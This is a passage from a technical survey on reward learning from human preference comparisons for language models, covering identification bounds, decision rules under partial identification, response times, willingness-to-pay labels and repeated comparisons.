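Assuming symmetry, as the sign estimator does, determines which response has the higher average but hardly changes the upper limit. Ruling out strong feelings narrows the range much more, but both assumptions are hard to defend for offensive or dangerous responses.

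The range also depends on sharpness, which cannot be estimated from the comparisons. Like distortion, the width of the range increases with sharpness. The range is 0.07 to 0.32 at a sharpness of 3 and −0.19 to 0.46 at a sharpness of 10. Missing answers also widen the range. If the 60% comes from the earlier example in which a tenth of evaluators skipped the question, the range at a sharpness of 5 becomes −0.15 to 0.44.

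Considering several pairs together can rule out combinations of gaps that the separate ranges allow. Suppose evaluators with these limits and a sharpness of 5 produce the running example's win rates of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. The average gap could be as low as 0.05 between A and B, or between B and C. But the gap between A and C, which is the sum of those two, must be at least 0.27, so they cannot both be that small.

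### Choosing a policy from a range

The usual practice is to fit one reward and act as if it were correct. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this as-if optimisation and argues that analysts should judge it by how well it performs in every situation they consider possible. A trainer can first discard any policy that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. If D's reward lies between those of C and A, this removes every policy that gives D less than 5.3% or more than 18.2% of the time. Manski sees no clearly best way to choose among the policies that remain, but describes three common rules:

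- *Worst case.* Choose the policy whose lowest possible reward is highest.
- *Minimax regret.* Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the policy that would have been best. Choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.
- *Averaging over a prior.* Give each possible answer a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected reward.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) compares the first two rules when each of two options has its own range. Suppose the average reward of A is between 0.3 and 0.9 and that of B is between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst-case rule selects B, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Choosing A could give up to 0.3 less reward than choosing B, while choosing B could give up to 0.5 less than choosing A, so minimax regret selects A if only one option is allowed. If mixing is allowed, it selects A 62.5% of the time, which limits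 the average loss to about 0.19. Mixing makes some error certain but prevents a very large one. Some governments might be reluctant to assign a policy at random, but a language model already samples its responses at random.

In the 60% example, we know a range for the gap, from −0.05 to 0.37, but not the level of either reward. If there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, minimax regret gives A with probability

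upper limit / (upper limit − lower limit) = 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05) ≈ 88%.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) credit this formula to Manski (2007) in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Here it limits the possible loss to 0.046, only slightly less than the 0.052 from always giving A.

The worst-case rule's choice can depend on where the trainer sets zero reward, which comparisons canndetermine. If the trainer sets B's reward to zero, the rule picks B because A could be worth as little as −0.05. Setting A's reward to zero instead makes the rule pick A, because B could then be worth as little as −0.37. Shifting zero makes no difference when the rewards are known. Minimax regret avoids the problem because it compares policies under the same reward function, so any constant added to the reward cancels.

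The rules also disagree about D, even if everyone accepts that its reward lies between those of C and A. With the penalty included and β = 1, the regret of a policy is its KL divergence from the policy that would have been best. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Policy's probability of D |
|---|---|
| Worst case, measuring rewards from C | 5.3% |
| Worst case, measuring rewards from the reference model's average | 10.0% |
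| Worst case, measuring rewards from D | 18.2% |
| Minimax regret | 10.6% |
| Prior: the reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.39 | 10.0% |
| Prior: the exponentiated reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4 | 11.5% |

In the second row, the policy leaves D at exactly its reference probability. This is an example of a wider pattern that Montiel Olea and colleagues describe, in which a planner who guards against the worst case keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

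Minimax regret doesn't require a zero point, but its result depends strongly on the limits of the reward range. If D's reward could be as high as 3, the rule would give D 23% of the time instead of 10.6%. If the reward had no upper or lower limit, every policy could have unlimited regret, so the rule couldn't choose among them.

A prior always gives an answer. The last two rows both treat D's reward as equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, but their answers differ because they use different scales for it. More comparisons of A, B and C would never correct a bad prior about D.

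#### Noisy estimates of the range

In practice, the trainer has to estimate the range from a finite sample. One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule dominates any other when the estimates are normally distributed and the data can leave open which of two options is better. The trainer therefore needs some further principle to reject even a rule that ignores the data.

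When the range is wide compared with the sampling error, minimax regret doesn't give a single answer either. Infinitely many rules achieve the smallest maximum regret, and they can recommend different actions for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of a government that has to predict a policy's effect from its effects in other countries, assuming that the policy has similar effects in similar countries. If the effect at home could differ from that in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, no simple cut-off rule minimises the maximum regret, and to minimise it the government has to choose at random for some results. They suggest using the minimax-regret rule that randomises least often.

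The same reasoning applies to a trainer who estimates D's reward from similar responses. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) proposes a compromise that averages over the quantities the data identify and takes the worst case only over the rest. The trainer would average over the sampling error in the reward gaps between A, B and C, and take the worst case only over D's reward.

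### Pessimistic reward estimates

In reinforcement learning, agents that learn from a fixed set of records can use a practical version of the worst-case rule, which Rawat calls the pessimism principle. It subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, with a larger penalty where there is less data. This counters the tendency of training to favour options whose estimated values happen to be too high.

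For preference data, the trainer could subtract two standard errors from each estimated reward gap. Suppose evaluators have now compared D with C 20 times, D has won 16, and the trainer treats the other rewards as known. The estimated gap is log 4, or 1.39, with a standard error of 0.56. If the trainer uses this estimate, the policy gives D 18.2% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the gap to 0.27, and the policy then gives D 6.8% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the pessimistic estimate leads the policy to give D 16.6% of the time. With no comparisons, the penalty is infinite and the policy never gives D.

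These results again depend on measuring the rewards from C. They also show a drawback of pessimism, because a policy that never gives D cannot benefit from it, even if D is the best response. According to Rawat, a pessimistic method's performance depends on how thoroughly the records cover what the best policy would do. If the records leave out some of that behaviour, no method is guaranteed to improve on the policy that produced them.

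Rawat tested methods of this kind on a simulated problem of pricing perishable stock, running each method 20 times. A standard method without pessimism earned 25% of the best possible return, and three pessimistic methods earned about 92%. A method that copied the past decisions did better than all of them, earning 97%. The records contained prices and sales rather than preferences, so the results don't show how much pessimism would help a language model.

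Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply bounds to preference data more directly. The test from Skalse and colleagues can show whether the remaining ambiguity could affect a given use of the reward, but not by how much. For each possible output, Lazzati and Metelli calculate the largest loss over all the rewards that fit the feedback, then choose the output for which this loss is smallest. When the output is an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another, the best choice is the midpoint of the range of values that fit the feedback, and the largest possible error is half the range's width.

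For the 60% example, the midpoint is 0.16, and it is wrong by at most 0.21. The standard estimate of 0.08 can be wrong by as much as 0.29.

The paper's experiment simulates a person called Alice, who values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner receives only one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, and must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. Rewards that fit this feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method estimates the midpoint, 0.20, and reports a largest possible error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits, which the paper says is what most existing methods use, could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

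The reported error is as useful as the estimate because it shows that six pieces of feedback haven't established which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the method needs only a moderate amount of data and computation, but the experiment has only three unknown rewards. The comparisons also record only which option won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, knowing how often each option was chosen would narrow the range further.

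*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* collects comparisons separately from the target population and from a protected group, and requires the policy to give the protected group at least a minimum average reward. Comparisons don't identify the zero point of the group's reward scale, so the trainer would need to set this minimum relative to a baseline such as the reference model's average reward.

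## Choosing further data to narrow the answer

If the range of answers is too wide to act on, more comparisons of the same kind won't narrow it. The trainer needs a different kind of data, such as the time each choice took or a second answer from the same person, and using each kind requires its own assumption.

### When choice frequencies reveal strength

Even labels without errors don't show how to trade one prompt off against another. The proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would want different models. Their labels would be identical, so any algorithm would pick the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

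*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* describes a model as a set of skills, called circuits, and a rule that sends each prompt to one of them. Training changes only the rule. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so many prompts have to share a circuit even when different circuits would suit them best. Choosing the shared circuit is like holding an election with the prompts as voters.

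Suppose a model must treat ten prompts alike. Answering directly is better by 0.1 on nine of them, because the answer is shorter. Double-checking is better by 5 on the tenth, because it catches a serious mistake. With perfect labels, the direct answer wins nine times out of ten, although double-checking is worth 0.41 more per prompt on average. The paper proves that for any pretrained model and any algorithm, there is some reward for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of circuits.

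The paper also tested whether labels penalise double-checking. For each of 50 reasoning questions, the researchers chose two correct answers, one of which rechecked its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human evaluator, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Those labels may well be right, since both answers were correct. Training does harm when it extends the preference to prompts where checking would have prevented an error.

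Both theorems assume that evaluators never make errors. Real evaluators do, and under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of their errors reveals how strong their preferences are. In the ten-prompt example, the direct answer would win about 52% of comparisons on each of the nine prompts, and double-checking would win 99% on the tenth.

The reply holds if the trainer knows the link function, sharpness is the same on every prompt and evaluators share one reward. The trainer also needs enough labels, on the same pairs or on pairs with similar features, to estimate the choice probabilities. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* objects that a response with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice would both lose nearly every comparison, so the model would treat them as equally bad.

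*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* adds a case in which the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly but preference strength still can't be recovered. Suppose a response with reward u beats one with reward v with probability u/(u + v). Rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 on one prompt give a win rate of 2/3, and so do rewards of 0.02 and 0.01 on another, although the first gap is 40 times the second. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are the logarithms of the true ones, and the choices can't be used to detect this. The guaranteed shortfall is even worse in this case, growing in proportion to the number of circuits.

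### Asking how much better

The simplest remedy is to ask labelers for a number. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner. In one judgment, the labeler put the value of replacing a response that was only the error message "#NAME?" with an explanation of data structures at 6.34. In another, the labeler put the value of getting the slightly more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family at 0.13.

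Training then fits the reward gap to the amount, w, by minimising

[r(better response) − r(worse response) − w]².

CDPO, the paper's version of DPO, fits the policy's implied rewards to the amounts in the same way. With unlimited data, the reward-based method finds the best available model if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeler.

The paper reports three training experiments:

- *Choosing between two models.* The models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could read all the answers and say which model they preferred. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.
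- *Simulated amounts.* A separate reward model supplied the labels for training a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.
- *Real amounts.* With the labelers' own judgments, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. When the researchers weighted each case by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. CDPO did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. It won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while DPO won 3.8%.

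The first experiment is the most direct evidence because it measures a person's choice between models, which is the subject of the theorem. But training in that experiment adjusted only the mix of two fixed models. In the third experiment, both methods scored close to chance on the basic measure.

The paper also argues that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes that the noise in choices about one pair is logistic but doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary from pair to pair.

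Labelers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, so they may have overstated what they would pay. Overstating every amount by the same factor would only change the unit, but overstating some kinds of improvement more than others would distort the trade-offs. The researchers also divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This is harmless when the target is one developer's preference, as in the paper, but when the target is an average over people, it assumes that everyone's feelings are equally strong overall.

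A trainer may not need many such numbers. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* cites a voting method that keeps the shortfall below a constant factor, and the number of ratings it needs grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of circuits. An option that requires less work is to have evaluators call a tie unless one response is much better. In the ten-prompt example, this would leave nine ties and one win for double-checking. This option works only when two levels of strength are enough.

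### What response times add

People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In *Time Will Tell* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this pattern to find the sign of an average reward gap without knowing the noise distribution. Their only substantial assumption is that a larger gap, in either direction, leads to a faster choice.

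Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators choose A over B, but the other 40 might feel more strongly. To check whether this outweighs the majority, the trainer keeps a running count of choices as evaluators make them. If the count for A never falls below the count for B, the average preference for A over B can't be negative.

This is because, at any moment, the people who have already answered are those whose gap is at least some size c in either direction. If A leads, more people favour A by at least c than favour B by at least c. Adding up these leads over all values of c gives the average gap, so the average gap must be positive if A always leads.

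For instance, A might lead by 12 to 6 after five seconds, by 35 to 20 after ten, and by 60 to 40 at the end. If B instead led by 25 to 5 after five seconds, the test would be inconclusive. The earlier population, where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, would produce this early lead for B because the people who lose most answer first. A trainer would then know not to trust the narrow majority.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the condition always holds in data from models with symmetric noise, including the logistic and normal ones, so someone who believes in the Bradley–Terry model loses nothing by using this test to find which response is better. But the test needs many timed comparisons of the same pair. When the choices come from different people, it also assumes that everyone's speed depends on the strength of their preference in the same way, so a slow reader with a strong preference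 would look indifferent.

#### The drift-diffusion model

A more specific model gives the size of the gap too. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, evidence for A over B starts at zero and drifts at an average speed equal to the reward gap, v, with random noise on top. The evaluator chooses A when the evidence reaches b and B when it reaches −b. This implies

P(A beats B) = σ(2bv) and average time = b × tanh(bv)/v,

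where σ is the logistic curve and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness of 2b, so more cautious evaluators are sharper.

Recording how long each choice takes lets the trainer separate sharpness from the size of the reward, which comparisons alone can't do. If A wins 2/3 of the time, bv is 0.35, so the gap v could be 0.35 with b = 1 or 0.17 with b = 2. The average choice takes 0.96 units of time if b = 1 and 3.85 if b = 2. With this data, the trainer no longer has to assume that sharpness is equal across prompts, but does have to assume that evidence is equally noisy per unit of time across prompts.

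*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this model to evaluators who share one reward. If b = 1 and choices of A and B count as 1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the reward gap. This helps most when evaluators almost always choose the same response. Gaps of 3 and 4 give win rates of 99.75% and 99.97%, which take thousands of comparisons to tell apart, but the average time is a quarter shorter at the larger gap. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training uses only choices, but polynomially when it also uses response times. The method outperformed choice-only training in synthetic tests and on a task with images.

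*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same model of choice to a system that must infer a new person's reward from examples in its prompt. It proves that the system can't do this for everyone if the examples record only which option won, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

#### The average over people who disagree

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let each evaluator have a different reward gap but assume that all share the same b. For the three earlier populations in which a response wins 51.2% of comparisons, the drift-diffusion model with a sharpness of one predicts these average times:

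| Population | Average reward gap | Time to choose the response | Time to choose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 | −2.3 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Everyone gains 0.047 | +0.047 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% gain 10, 70% lose 0.835 | +2.4 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The method weights each choice by how long it took, with fast choices counting for more. With these weights, a person's weighted choice equals their reward gap on average, so the mean over everyone is the average gap. One choice per person is enough, and the choices can be anonymous. To estimate b, the distance the evidence has to travel, the method uses the very fastest choices. In the first instants noise matters much more than drift, so the share of people who have already answered depends mainly on b.

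Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people about whether to take a smaller payment today or a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the estimated weights on money and delay pointed about 4° away from the average of the individual estimates, compared with about 6° or 7° for a standard fit. The gain is modest, and the task had only two features and involved almost no reading.

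Reading time is the main obstacle to using response times for language models. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people spend reading the options may depend on the text, and long answers could easily take more time to read than to judge. Very fast choices, which the estimate of b relies on, may come from people who didn't read the answers at all.

Most alignment datasets don't record response times, but MultiPref does, with four labels for each comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* is a training method that assumes only that the same person's faster choices reflect stronger preferences. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% of the data to match standard training. With the real times in MultiPref it did poorly, perhaps because workers also had to fill in ratings and reasons. Using workers' answers about whether each preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench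 2 score by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Agreement among the four labels worked better, adding 3.0 points. Agreement uses the choice proportions that a majority vote discards, so the result partly supports the Bradley–Terry reply. It also has the same weakness, because agreement can't distinguish a strong preference from a mild one that everybody shares.

### Several answers from one evaluator

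Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish populations that pooled data can't, and the answers also help to estimate the average reward gap. In the earlier population, half the people choose A with probability 2/3 + τ and half with probability 2/3 − τ. With τ = 0.2, the average reward gap is 0.87, but a standard fit gives 0.69. If everyone answers twice, 48.4% choose A both times, compared with 44.4% if everyone had the same probability. The 0.04 difference is the variance of the choice probability across people.

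Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Dividing the 0.04 by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap, d, gives an approximate variance, V, for the reward gaps. The predicted win rate then becomes

σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V,

where σ″ measures how the curve bends. Setting this equal to 2/3 gives d = 0.88, very close to the truth. The correction works only when disagreement is moderate. With τ = 0.3 the true average gap is 1.41, but no positive d satisfies the equation.

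The two answers can be about different pairs. Shirali and colleagues train a second model on any two labels from the same person, and use it to predict how often someone would repeat a choice. This takes little extra work, because many project teams already know which labels came from the same person and would only need to keep that information.

#### A consistent loss that discards disagreement

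With one label from every type of evaluator on every pair, a trainer can find the best policy exactly. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all types agree. The probability that everyone independently chooses A is the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing it by the probability that everyone chooses B gives

exp(sum of everyone's reward gaps),

so the log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the number of types times the average gap.

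In the earlier example with three groups of readers, the medium summary beats the short one 50.3% of the time, although its average reward is lower by 0.33. Among triples of labels where all three groups agree, it wins 27% of the time. That gives log-odds of −1, which divided by three is the correct average difference of −0.33. But the groups agree only 9.4% of the time, so keeping only the unanimous triples discards more than 90% of the labels.

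They prove that this waste is unavoidable for losses that depend on the responses only through the policy and reference model. With more than three types who follow the Bradley–Terry model, any such loss that trains the policy directly and always finds the right answer must ignore every pair with a disagreement.

They tested the loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The test doesn't show how much labelling the method would need, because the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. For the two summaries above, that would take about 32 labels per usable pair.

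A less wasteful method is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average their rewards, and relabel the data with the average. It uses every label, but each type needs enough data to fit its own model.

#### How many repeats are enough

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a trainer can rank models by average reward. They assume, as in the work on distortion, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sharpness, which the trainer knows. If Δ is the smallest difference between two models' average rewards, the number of repeats needed per person grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can do better.

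The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap, cap it at the largest possible value and average the results, but this needs many more repeats, on the order of 1/Δ². If someone's true gap is at the cap, chance can push the capped estimate down but not up, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that bias.

One of the better methods gives a person who chose A w times and B l times the score

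(1 + ½ + … + 1/w) − (1 + ½ + … + 1/l),

divided by the sharpness. The expected score approaches the person's true gap exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. In the population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the average score is +0.02 with one answer per person, −0.03 with five and −0.18 with ten. Five answers are therefore enough to get the sign right, given a large enough number of people. The size is still far from −2.3, because ten answers can't show whether someone who always rejects a response loses 3 or 10.

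The proof that fewer repeats can't work uses observational equivalence. With d answers per person, the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a person's choice probability. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that match on all of these averages but have average gaps of opposite sign.

Another of their methods is to stop asking each person at a random point and give later answers more weight to compensate. It needs only a constant number of answers per person on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations. Even this would require a change in practice, because the answers must be repeated votes on the same task and pair. In January 2024 Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each. The answers must also be independent, since people who remember their first answer and repeat it would seem to feel more strongly than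 they do.

### Benchmark responses, bundles and lotteries

Some gaps call for a different question rather than more information about each answer.

For a given prompt, a trainer can compare every response with the same benchmark response, Z. This connects the comparison graph, so a trainer who knows the link function can find the reward gap between any two responses. If the link function is unknown but the same for all pairs, the comparisons still identify the order of the responses, since a better response loses to Z less often.

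Response times allow an even weaker assumption, that the noise in each pair is symmetric. Suppose Z beats both X and Y 80% of the time. By symmetry, the 20% who prefer X to Z are matched by another 20% who prefer Z by more than twice the average gap. This second group is the fastest quarter of those who chose Z. If the fastest quarter take up to six seconds against X but only four against Y, Z's advantage over X is smaller than its advantage over Y, so X is better than Y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive the general rule, which uses the fastest (1 − p)/p of those who chose Z, where p is Z's win rate.

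*Bundles of answers.* Asking someone to choose between two bundles of answers shows how they weigh improvements on different prompts. A person who would rather fix a medical error than improve the style of two other answers values the first change more than the other two combined. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that a full set of such choices between models identifies the reward up to one common unit and a constant for each prompt, if the choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The labeler has to read every answer in both bundles, and the paper suggests that choosing between two complete models could take weeks.

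A trainer can also ask which of two preferences is stronger. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that such rankings can identify the reward except for its zero point and unit.

Choices between gambles, discussed earlier for multi-step behaviour, reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps even when people make no errors, provided people take probabilities at face value. They can't show whether one person cares more than another.

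### Matching the data to the gap

Before trying any of these, a trainer can use the bounds in the previous section to check whether closing the gap would change the decision. The table also includes remedies from earlier sections. It omits reweighting the pairs because that can reveal that a model is wrong but adds no information.

| What comparisons leave open | Further data | Added assumption | Main cost |
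|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between responses in separate parts of the comparison graph | Comparisons that join the parts, for example with a common benchmark | The same link function for every pair | A few extra comparisons per prompt |
| How much one prompt matters relative to another | Willingness to pay | Money has a constant value, and stated amounts are honest | About 6–10% more time per label |
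| The same | Choices between bundles of answers | Values add up across prompts | Much more reading per choice |
| Relative gap sizes when choices contain no errors | Lotteries | People maximise expected reward | Unfamiliar questions |
| Sharpness, as opposed to the size of the rewards | Response times | The drift-diffusion model, with equally noisy evidence on every prompt | Removing reading time |
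| The sign of the average gap when the noise is unknown | Response times for many choices between the same pair | Larger gaps lead to faster choices, in the same way for everyone | Many labels per pair |
| The average reward of people who disagree | One timed choice per person | The drift-diffusion model, with the same b for everyone | Removing reading time |
| The same | Repeated answers from each person | The Bradley–Terry model with a known common sharpness, and independent answers | Several labels per person on each pair |
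| Which preferences occur together | Best-of-three choices | Normally distributed rewards | One more response to read |
| Whether evaluators missed something | An independent check of the responses | The check finds what evaluators miss | Expert time or reliable tools |
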